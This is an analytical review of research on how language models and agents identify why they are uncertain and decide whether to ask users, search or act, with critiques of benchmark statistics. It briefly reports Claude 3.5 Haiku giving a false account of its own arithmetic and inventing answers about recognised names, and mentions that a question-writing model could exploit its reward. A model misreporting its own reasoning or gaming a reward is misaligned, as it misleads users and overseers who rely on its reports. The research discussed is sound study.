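A model's answers may be better evidence of why it is uncertain than its own diagnosis. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, collect ten answers to a question and, if they vary enough, give them to a second model, which decides whether the cause is ambiguity, missing knowledge or both.

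The main example is "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Some answers name Arthur Meighen and mention that he took office in July, while others name Robert Borden and mention that he served until July. The answers agree on the facts and differ only in which meaning of "in 1920" they use, so the second model attributes the uncertainty to the question's ambiguity. A search wouldn't resolve this, because it would turn up the same two names.

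Another question is how energy changes form when someone turns on a battery-powered flashlight. Five of the ten answers start with electrical energy and five with chemical energy. The second model concludes that some answers miss the fact that a battery stores chemical energy. If the answers about Canada had also split evenly between the two men, the entropy would be the same for both questions, but the explanations show what each disagreement is about.

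To check the diagnoses, the researchers clarified each question and measured how much the entropy of the answers fell. If the diagnoses are correct, entropy should fall most where the second model had attributed the uncertainty to the question.

| Dataset and model | Fall when the diagnosis was ambiguity | Fall when it was both | Fall when it was missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama3-8B | 37% | 28% | 24% |
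| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 42% | 32% | 30% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama3-8B | 67% | 54% | 52% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | 28% | 24% | 24% |

The order is right every time, but the differences are modest. Clarification also helped a good deal when the diagnosed cause of uncertainty was missing knowledge, perhaps because a clearer question contains extra information or because many of the diagnoses were wrong. Nan and colleagues acknowledge that, without true labels, they cannot say how accurate the diagnoses are.

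They then tested whether the second model could identify the missing fact. For difficult physics and chemistry questions, they searched the web for whatever the model identified as missing and added a short passage to the question. On the questions GPT-4o was uncertain about, its accuracy rose from 30% to 72% in physics and from 37% to 74% in chemistry. Llama3-8B gained only 5 to 6 points. Searching for the original question might also have helped, so some of the improvement may not depend on identifying the missing fact.

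Of the 40 questions the researchers inspected, the model still got 23 wrong after receiving the passage, usually because of faulty logic or arithmetic. ConfuseBench would count many of those errors as failures of capability. A system that had only the label "missing knowledge" would keep searching when it needed to calculate more carefully.

Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, make a finer division, into four sources. A model rewrites the question, clarifies the rewritten version, answers it and then checks its answer, and the system repeats the whole chain several times. Each source has its own estimate:

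- **Surface form**, or trouble with the phrasing, is how much the wording changes when the model rewrites the question.
- **Aleatoric** uncertainty, which here means ambiguity, is how much the meaning changes when the model clarifies it.
- **Epistemic** uncertainty is the entropy of the answers after checking.
- **Operational** uncertainty, such as slips in arithmetic, is how much the answers change during checking.

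The operational estimate is a useful addition because neither a search nor a question to the user would fix an arithmetic error. But there is little evidence that the four estimates measure what their names suggest. The researchers tested whether each could identify questions that a model got wrong more than 30% of the time. Across three datasets, the AUROC was 0.87 to 0.96 for the epistemic estimate, 0.55 to 0.84 for the operational one, and 0.45 to 0.53 for the ambiguity one, which is about chance. The researchers attribute the poor result for ambiguity to datasets with few ambiguous questions. If so, the test could not show whether that estimate works. The epistemic estimate is just the entropy of the final answers, so, like input clarification, it would treat uncertainty about a coin toss as ignorance.

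### What a correct report might show

Suppose an assistant says that it cannot tell when "the game" starts because there are two games today, and suppose that it is right. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Access to an internal state.** Something inside the model registers that it is torn between two readings, and the report depends on that.
- **Inference from the wording.** The model notices that the question fails to say which game, as any careful reader would.
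- **A learned phrase.** Training has made "Which one do you mean?" a common reply to questions of this sort, and the model would write it whether or not it was unsure.

An assistant may need only the wording of a question to tell that its uncertainty comes from ambiguity or chance. The word "coin" indicates that the outcome of a coin toss depends on chance, and "the game" is unclear to anyone who knows there are two games. But the wording of "What year did they sign the treaty?" is the same whether or not a model has learned the year. To report ignorance correctly, a model needs some information about itself, even if only a record of how it did on similar questions.

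Nan and colleagues show that a second model can infer something about why a first model is uncertain from its answers alone, without access to its internal state. When Llama3-8B read its own answers instead, the gap between ambiguity and missing knowledge was smaller than with the stronger second model on AmbigQA (6 points instead of 13) but larger on OpenBookQA (21 instead of 15). Llama3-8B therefore had no consistent advantage in reading its own answers.

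### Signs of a learned habit

If a report reflects a stable internal state, it should not depend much on how someone asks for it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked for an answer, the models nearly always gave one. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on no more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly said yes to 60–80% of the ambiguous ones.

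Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but do not act on it. However, several models also labelled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so they recognise ambiguity less well than this conclusion suggests. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, labelling roughly 90% of the clear questions correctly but no more than 27% of the ambiguous ones.

GPT-4o took both this test and ConfuseBench. It hardly ever asked for clarification when it was free to just answer, but when a prompt made it choose a remedy, it attributed its uncertainty to the question about 71% of the time. The two tests use different questions, but such a large difference suggests that how often the model cites ambiguity depends more on the prompt than on its uncertainty.

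Prompts can also improve models' reports. *Metacognition in LLMs* describes experiments in which telling a model that it has good metacognition brought its expressed confidence closer to the consistency of its answers. Models may therefore be able to report information that their usual confident tone hides.

A model can also give a fluent but wrong account of its own reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. A model that says "I don't have enough information" could likewise be repeating an explanation it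 learned from human text, rather than reporting why it is uncertain.

### Internal signs of ambiguity

A model can use its internal states to report why it is uncertain only if those states differ from one source of uncertainty to another. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, found signs of such a difference in three small models. A classifier that used the models' internal activity separated ambiguous from clear questions with 91–97% accuracy, and a single neuron sometimes carried most of the signal. Changing the activity of a few such neurons could make a model decline to answer ambiguous questions that it had previously answered.

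Staliūnaitė and colleagues had much less success with one of the same models on the same dataset, and the choice of questions may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues compared questions that lacked a detail such as a time or place with questions that had enough context. A classifier may be able to separate the two kinds by detecting a date, even if there is no sign that the model found the other question unclear.

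Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, checked for this problem in six models, using three kinds of unanswerable question: mathematics problems with a quantity missing, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and questions that nobody can answer. A classifier trained on one set of mathematics problems also worked on another, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97. A classifier trained on questions that nobody can answer scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on a set of mathematics problems, as if the models represented the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

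However, a program that looked only at the words, without a language model, could identify the unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.94. The answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources and differed in style. After the researchers removed what the words alone could predict, the classifier's score on the mathematics problems exceeded 0.65 in three of the six models. Kamiński and colleagues therefore leave it open whether models represent the two kinds separately.

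### What stated confidence reflects

Changing a model's internal state while keeping the text the same tests more directly whether the model can access that state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that conversation alone cannot separate genuine introspection from invention. Its experiments insert the internal pattern for a known concept into a model and check whether the model detects it. In some situations, models detected the concept and named it correctly, which they could not have done from the wording alone. However, detecting an added concept is different from detecting that a fact is missing.

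Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did something similar with confidence in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. It normally abstained on 28% of them. The researchers then measured how its internal activity differed between questions where it was more confident and those where it was less confident, and added or subtracted that difference as it answered. Its abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

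So an internal state affects whether the model answers. The size of the effect is less surprising given that the researchers measured confidence partly by how little probability the model gave to abstaining. The model's internal activity just before it answered also predicted poorly whether it would be right, with an AUROC of 0.59.

The confidence a model states in words is a partly separate signal. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later they decided whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Confidence calculated from the answers' probabilities showed no such gap.

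In four models that answered without first reasoning in writing, Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that the probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand behind its answer. This gives the model some access to what it is likely to do, but not to whether it is right or why it is unsure.

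### Why confident errors go unnoticed

Training can make models' self-assessment more accurate. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what models learn from this training. They trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from different categories than the training questions. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards.

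The researchers define accuracy as the probability that a model gives to the right option. They compare it with consistency, which is

1 − H / log₂ M

where H is the entropy of the model's answers and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when every option is equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. It does not depend on which option is right, as these cases with four options show:

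| The model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on a wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

The predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy on arithmetic questions close to those in its training. On medical topics outside its training, they correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Most of the models showed the same pattern. When models trained on arithmetic were asked about science or medicine, their predictions tracked consistency instead of accuracy.

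A model that relies on consistency cannot distinguish the first two rows of the table. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the score expected from guessing. Its true accuracy was near zero on many of them because it reliably chose the same wrong option. Yax and colleagues reason that a model has access only to its own beliefs, and that a false belief learned from text can be as firm as a true one.

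They call consistency tracking first-person metacognition, because the model detects something about its own state. Accuracy tracking is more like the knowledge of an outside observer who has watched the model answer similar questions. It could catch some confident errors, but only on familiar topics. It also developed later in training. Neither signal identifies the source of the uncertainty, and consistency, like entropy, is the same for the coin and the treaty. The models were small and answered without written reasoning, so larger models that reason first may learn something more general.

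### When a familiar name stands in for knowledge

Claude 3.5 Haiku also has an internal signal for whether the subject of a question is familiar. Anthropic found that the model declines to answer by default, because a group of internal features (patterns of activity that each correspond to a concept) is active from the start and pushes it to reply that it lacks information. When a question mentions someone very familiar to the model, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and things suppress this default, and the model answers. The invented name "Michael Batkin" does not suppress the default, so the model declines.

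The researchers confirmed the mechanism by switching on the features for a known answer, which made the model claim quite consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess. The wording of the question had not changed, so the model's usual "I don't know" depends at least partly on an internal state.

This mechanism can misfire when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Recognition suppresses the refusal, and the model makes up a plausible answer. Anthropic cautions that its methods capture only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

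The same mechanism could mislead an assistant about the treaty. If two famous states signed it, their names might be enough to switch off the refusal, and the assistant would invent a year instead of looking it up. The assistant might admit that it did not know the year if the signatories were obscure, even if it knew just as much about that treaty.

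## Whether diagnosing the source improves what agents do

An agent can correctly identify the source of its uncertainty and still fail its task, or get the source wrong and recover, for instance by asking the customer after a search turns up nothing. The practical test of diagnosis is therefore whether it helps agents complete more tasks. Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of this in September 2026, using a system called PROUR ("proactive uncertainty routing") with the simulated customers of τ-bench.

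At each step, PROUR can clarify by asking the customer, verify by having another model check a fact, or act. The checking model can read the company's records and policies but cannot change anything. Acting includes ordinary tool calls when the next call is already clear.

### How PROUR chooses

The design is based on the count of 19,022 steps mentioned earlier. In about nine in ten of them, the agent lacked information about the world. GPT-5.5 labelled the steps, and the researchers corrected its labels by hand. In about 57% of the steps, the agent needed to find a record, check its current state or read a policy. Another 32% were also counted as missing facts about the world, but many of these were closer to slips, such as a flight search with the origin and destination swapped, a total of $255 that should have been $305, and questions to the customer that the agent could have answered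 with its own tools. The count also includes uncertainty that agents handled well, so it shows where the missing information was but doesn't explain why tasks failed.

PROUR has the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B read the conversation five separate times, each time writing down one thing the customer might want. For each reading, the model proposes four next actions, each a tool and its settings. PROUR pools these proposals into one list and calculates each action's probability under each reading. It then splits the entropy of the next action, as described earlier, into two parts. Disagreement between the readings is a sign of ambiguity, and the entropy that remains once the reading is fixed is a sign of missing facts.

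Suppose a customer asks for a "later" flight. Four readings point to a search for flights this evening and one to a search for flights tomorrow, and no reading leaves any doubt about the next action. The overall prediction is 80% to 20%, so

0.72 = 0.72 + 0

and the agent should ask what "later" means. Now suppose all five readings agree on the flight, but each leaves the agent evenly split between changing the ticket and refusing because of the fare rules. Then

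1 = 0 + 1

and the agent should read the fare rules. PROUR applies these tests in order:

1. If disagreement between readings exceeds 0.25, clarify.
2. Otherwise, if the remaining entropy exceeds 0.20, verify.
3. Otherwise, act.

PROUR always clarifies the goal before checking facts, because which fact is worth checking may depend on the goal. If the customer wants to leave tonight, for example, looking for seats tomorrow is pointless. But a quick search might show that only one later flight has any seats, which would leave little to ask about. A value-of-information calculation would compare the two orders instead of always using the same one.

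Li and colleagues set the thresholds on 240 labelled retail steps, of which 60 called for clarifying, 90 for verifying and 90 for acting. They tried every pair of values from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.01 and kept the pair that best matched the labels. The resulting threshold for asking is low enough that, in the example, one reading out of five that differed from the rest was enough to pass it.

The labels do not always reflect who has the information. The labelling instructions treat a customer's missing email address or order number as a missing fact about the world and so mark verifying as the correct choice, even though the customer may be the only one who can supply it. The remaining entropy can also be misleading. If an agent could equally well open the reservation or the flight list first, PROUR counts the split between these two good actions as a full bit of missing facts. Methods that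 treat varied answers as a sign of ignorance make the same mistake on questions with several right answers.

### Whether the gain exceeds chance

The table shows how often Qwen3-8B completed its tasks with each method, averaged over three runs. Ask-before-Plan, which asks about missing details before it plans, was the best of the earlier methods compared. "Clarify only" and "verify only" are PROUR with one of its options switched off. With the plain prompt, Qwen3-8B chooses between clarifying, verifying and acting without calculating entropy.

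| Method | Retail (115 tasks) | Airline (50 tasks) | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 16.80% | 18.00% | 17.40% | 28.9 |
| Ask-before-Plan | 23.19% | 24.00% | 23.60% | 23.5 |
| Clarify only | 24.30% | 26.00% | 25.15% | 23.2 |
| Verify only | 15.70% | 30.00% | 22.85% | 30.7 |
| Plain prompt | 23.50% | 28.00% | 25.75% | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 27.00% | 29.33% | 28.17% | 21.3 |

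PROUR has the highest average, but its lead over the plain prompt is only 2.4 points. That amounts to about four more retail tasks out of 115 in each run, and less than one more airline task out of 50. The standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation in a success rate p over n tasks, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

PROUR's standard error is 4.1 points on retail and 6.4 on airline, or 3.8 for the average of the two. The plain prompt has almost the same standard error, so the standard error of the difference between them is a little over 5 points. If the three runs were fully independent, it would still be about 3. A gap usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation, and the gap between these two methods is less than one standard error whether or not the runs are independent. Both methods attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison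 could be more precise, but it can't be made from the published averages.

PROUR scores 10.8 points higher than the base agent, more than twice the larger standard error, so the method as a whole probably helps. But the results do not show that splitting the entropy works better than asking the model where to look.

Differences in set-up can also change these figures by more than 2.4 points. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a method that asks the customer questions. It completed 17.8% of tasks with Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues rebuilt the method for their comparison, and it completed 22.85% with the same model and the same number of retail and airline tasks.

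Verifying alone did best on airline tasks, but it beat PROUR by only one success in 150 runs, which is effectively a tie. On retail tasks it did slightly worse than the base agent. It also had a lower average than clarifying alone, which is surprising if the agent lacks facts about the world at nine steps in ten. A likely reason is that the base agent already looks up many facts as it works, so a separate checking step adds less than expected.

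Li and colleagues then repeated the comparison on τ³-bench, a later version that adds telecom tasks, without adjusting the thresholds. PROUR completed 29.0% of tasks, compared with 26.3% for the plain prompt and 27.2% for the best earlier method. This mildly supports PROUR, since it beat the plain prompt again. But both versions include retail and airline tasks, so the two results are not fully independent. On the τ³-bench airline tasks, the plain prompt completed 36% and PROUR 30%.

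PROUR and the plain prompt differed much more in their diagnoses than in their success rates. On 240 airline steps not used to set the thresholds, PROUR's choices had an F1 score of 0.74, compared with 0.54 for the plain prompt's. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. Yet PROUR's success rate on τ-bench's airline tasks was only 1.3 points higher. Perhaps most wrong choices did little harm because the agent could try the other source next, or perhaps most tasks failed for reasons that no diagnosis would have fixed.

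None of these comparisons includes an agent that can both ask the customer and look things up but measures only its total uncertainty. Such an agent could look things up whenever it was unsure, then ask the customer if that did not help. When lookups take little effort, the earlier calculations suggest that it would lose little by not knowing the source of its uncertainty. Testing it against PROUR would do more to settle the dispute between the views than any result in the table.

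PROUR also uses a lot of computing despite its low number of steps. Each decision takes 30 model calls: five to write the readings, 20 to propose actions and five to score them. A task took 697 seconds on average. When Li and colleagues allowed only 16 of these decisions per task, success was 29.4% and the time fell to 559 seconds. With a limit of four, success was 25.8%, the same as for the plain prompt, and the time was 481 seconds.

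### How much depends on the questions

Once PROUR has chosen a source, a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters writes the question. Li and colleagues trained this model on retail tasks. With the untrained version and the same choice of sources, the agent completed 22.5% of tasks instead of 28.2%. Training therefore added 5.7 percentage points, more than twice PROUR's lead over the plain prompt. The agent completed 28.8% of tasks when DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model without special training, wrote the questions.

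The reward for this training comes from Deng and colleagues, who used it for questions to the customer:

reward = log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)

Here the goal is a written description of what the customer really wants, and P is the probability the question writer assigns to it. Deng and colleagues average the log probabilities over the words of the description so that long goals do not distort the reward. A question that reveals something useful makes the true goal more probable and earns a positive reward. Staying silent earns 0, and a distracting question can earn a negative reward. PROUR uses the same reward for its checks, but replaces the goal with the correct next tool call.

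A question writer could exploit this reward if simulated customers revealed everything in reply to "Can you tell me more?" So during training, the customers gave details only when asked specific, relevant questions.

Deng and colleagues tested their question writer with five agents. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. When an untrained 8-billion-parameter model wrote the questions instead, it asked 2.6 per task, and average success fell slightly, from 23.6% to 23.0%. They also trained a version with rewards from a language model that judged the quality of each question. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, that version lowered success from 15.4% with no questions to 13.2%. Questions that look good can evidently distract an agent without getting it any information it needs.

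Their most informative result may be that Qwen3-8B's success rate rose only from 15.4% to 18% when they gave it the customer's full intentions at the start, which removed the need for questions. The agent still failed more than four in five tasks, so even a perfect diagnosis of ambiguity could not have helped it much.

The 18% is not a strict limit. On airline tasks, the agent did slightly better when it asked questions (17.3%) than when it had the full instructions (16%), and in a separate test that allowed more questions, average success exceeded 21%. Deng and colleagues suggest that an agent can make better use of details when they arrive one at a time. But with only 50 airline tasks, the difference between 17.3% and 16% is less than one task per run.

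Stronger agents gained at least as much as weaker ones. In Deng and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 33.3% to 39.7%, while the weakest agent, GLM-4-32B, gained only 1.5 points. PROUR raised Qwen3-32B from 25.2% to 40.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 37.1% to 48.2%. Both agents did almost as well when an untrained 8-billion-parameter model wrote PROUR's questions, reaching 38.7% and 46.9%. Li and colleagues did not test the plain prompt with these two agents, so it is unclear how much of their gain comes from the entropy split.

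The thresholds also depend on the model. When GLM-4-32B both calculated the entropies and carried out the tasks, PROUR completed 33.3% of them with the thresholds set for Qwen3-8B and 37.0% with those set for GLM-4-32B. A company that changed models would therefore have to set the thresholds again, though it could reuse the labelled steps, as Li and colleagues did.

### Recognising a vague request

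Asking the agent for two figures at each step is a way to separate the sources with less computation. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent rate its confidence in its next action and, separately, how incomplete the user's request is, from 0 (everything is specified) to 1 (critical details are missing). The agent must ask for clarification if it rates incompleteness at 0.5 or above.

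Matsnev tested this on shopping tasks and tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household. Half the requests had details removed, such as the colour of a product or the place to put a mug. If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version and continued. Five models attempted 100 tasks of each type, once with the two figures and once with a single confidence figure. The table shows their average results.

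| Measure | Single figure | Two figures |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for asking, shopping | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| F1 for asking, household | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Tasks completed, shopping | 10.0% | 10.3% |
| Tasks completed, household | 41.2% | 37.3% |

The improvement in F1 is large, but the comparison makes the method look better than it is. When half of the requests are incomplete, an agent that always asked would catch every incomplete request and be right half the time, for an F1 of 0.67. The two-figure agents had a lower F1 than that on shopping tasks and about the same on household tasks. They chose correctly whether to ask on 49% of shopping tasks, which is no better than chance, and on 68% of household tasks.

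Although the agents got better at asking, they did not complete more shopping tasks. The fall on household tasks came from one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which dropped from 54.0% to 22.9%. The average for the other four models rose from 38.0% to 40.9%.

Matsnev also ran the agents on three sets of ordinary tasks with no details removed. Across all five sets, average success was 28.6% with a single figure and 27.0% with two. Matsnev calls this drop "capability dilution" and found runs in which the agent spent much of its reasoning debating whether the request was complete, then gave little thought to its next action. That could well happen, but the average difference is weak evidence for it, because with about 2,500 runs per method the standard error is about 1.3 points and a gap of 1.6 could easily be chance. The drop was much larger for GPT-5.1 on copies of real websites, from 32.1% to 19.2%.

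In *Know When to Trust the Skill*, Unlu (2026) prompted a model to keep its confidence in its own knowledge separate from its trust in an outside tool. The model made the right choice on all 150 test items, both with and without this separation in the prompt. As Unlu acknowledges, the separation would not have changed the choice on any of these items, so the test is no evidence for or against it.

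### Putting a price on the user's time

An agent that must ask whenever a request seems incomplete will ask about trivial details as readily as important ones. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that weighs the benefit of each question against the effort of answering it. The agent assigns probabilities to the things the user might want, considers the likely replies to each possible question, and estimates how much each reply would improve its final choice. If the best question's expected improvement exceeds a set threshold for that effort, the agent asks it and repeats the calculation. It stops when no question exceeds the threshold.

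In one test, the agent had to identify either one of 100 animals, for 1 point, or one of 15 diseases, for 10 points. In others, it had to predict which flight a user would choose or shop from a vague request. Dong and colleagues compared this value-based agent with four simpler kinds. One never asked questions, one asked a fixed number, one decided for itself when to ask, and one kept asking until its stated confidence passed a threshold. The researchers tried several thresholds and fixed numbers of questions and kept whichever scored best. The value-based agent had no such setting to adjust, yet it matched or beat the best of the simpler agents in 18 of 20 conditions.

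The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash scored on the mixture of animals and diseases as the price of a question rose.

| Price per question | Best rival | Rival's score | Value-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

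The threshold that competes best with the value-based agent changes with the penalty for each question, so a developer who settled on one threshold would often have the wrong one. The value-based agent also adapts to the stakes. At the same penalty per question, it kept asking questions about a disease for several rounds after the confidence-based agent had stopped, because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal.

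The agent's losses at the two highest question penalties suggest that its calculation was inaccurate. It always had the option of never asking, so an exact calculation would do at least as well as that on average. At a penalty of 0.20 the agent scored below zero, which means it overestimated how much its questions would help. Looking only one question ahead would tend to make an agent stop asking too early, so poor probabilities are a more likely cause. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for diseases.

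These results favour deciding by the value of information over deciding by a single confidence figure, at least when questions are not too burdensome. The experiments did not compare this approach with diagnosing the source of uncertainty, because only the user had the missing information, so the agent never had to choose between asking and searching. The researchers also supplied the possible actions and questions in advance. Li and colleagues compared a related method, SAGE-Agent, which asks the question with the highest estimated value. It completed 21.1% of the τ-bench tasks, but it too could ask only the customer.

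### Evidence that thinking cannot supply

A value calculation can rank only the options an agent has. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) illustrate this in *Before Agents Decide* with a Rubik's Cube. Someone solving the puzzle can turn the whole cube to see another side, which leaves the puzzle unchanged but makes the next move easier to judge. An agent whose interface shows only one face cannot do this, and it will not learn the colours on the other faces however long it reasons about the one it sees.

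The psychologists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio called such moves epistemic actions in 1994, because they improve a person's evidence without directly advancing the task. Liu and colleagues include three kinds:

- **Getting missing evidence**, by searching or asking a question.
- **Reworking evidence** that is already there, for example by sorting it or drawing a diagram.
- **Creating new evidence** with an experiment. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, an agent can build a circuit to find out whether an unknown material conducts electricity.

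PROUR's choice between the user and the world doesn't clearly cover the last two. Nobody could tell the agent about the material, and no record contains the answer. Reworking evidence is like the earlier question of whether 3,599 is prime, where the assistant had all the information it needed but had not yet put it in a useful form.

A low success rate in the experiments above may reflect poor tools instead of a poor diagnosis, because an agent that correctly recognises a missing fact but cannot obtain it will do no better than one that never noticed. Liu and colleagues propose separating the two causes by comparing agents that are told which epistemic action to take with agents that have the same action available but are not told when to use it. The difference in success would measure how often agents fail to recognise what they need.

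Their article presents an argument and a research plan but no experiments. PROUR comes fairly close to the proposed test, because the base agent already had the tools that the checking model used to read records. Some of PROUR's gain must come from using those tools at better times. But PROUR also added a trained question writer and many more model calls, so its results do not isolate the effect of better timing.

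### Agents and chatbots in everyday use

Companies have far more data on how agents behave with real users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns:

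| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Nearly half of the agent's stops were about what the user wanted. But a third were for test results, diagnostic information or access, which the user could supply and the agent could not get for itself. A system that sent every factual question to its tools would have handled these cases badly, even if it were good at telling an ambiguous request from a gap in its own knowledge.

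Anthropic sees Claude's more frequent questions on complex tasks as a sign that it is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. The increase could also arise simply because complex tasks involve more decisions. An agent with the same small chance of asking at each decision would ask more often on complex tasks, even if it could not tell when it was unsure.

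The reasons in the table describe what the questions were about, not what led Claude to ask them. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, so some of the questions may be learned responses to certain kinds of request. Counting how often an agent stops doesn't show whether its questions were well chosen. Researchers could test that by running the same tasks with and without the questions and comparing the results.

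Chatbots often make the opposite mistake and answer when they should have checked or asked. For its 2026 benchmark *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on five criteria, including whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

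A search could have fixed the outdated answers. For the rules that differ across the UK, a chatbot could have asked where the user lived or set out the rules for each nation. Good diagnosis should prevent such errors, but the answers do not show that diagnosis failed. The chatbot may have had no uncertainty to diagnose, in which case the fault was in its calibration. It may have been uncertain and answered anyway, or it may have misidentified the source of its uncertainty.

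A chatbot that keeps changing its answer when asked the same question every day may well be unsure. But Full Fact tested finished products, and a model update or a new search result could also change an answer overnight.
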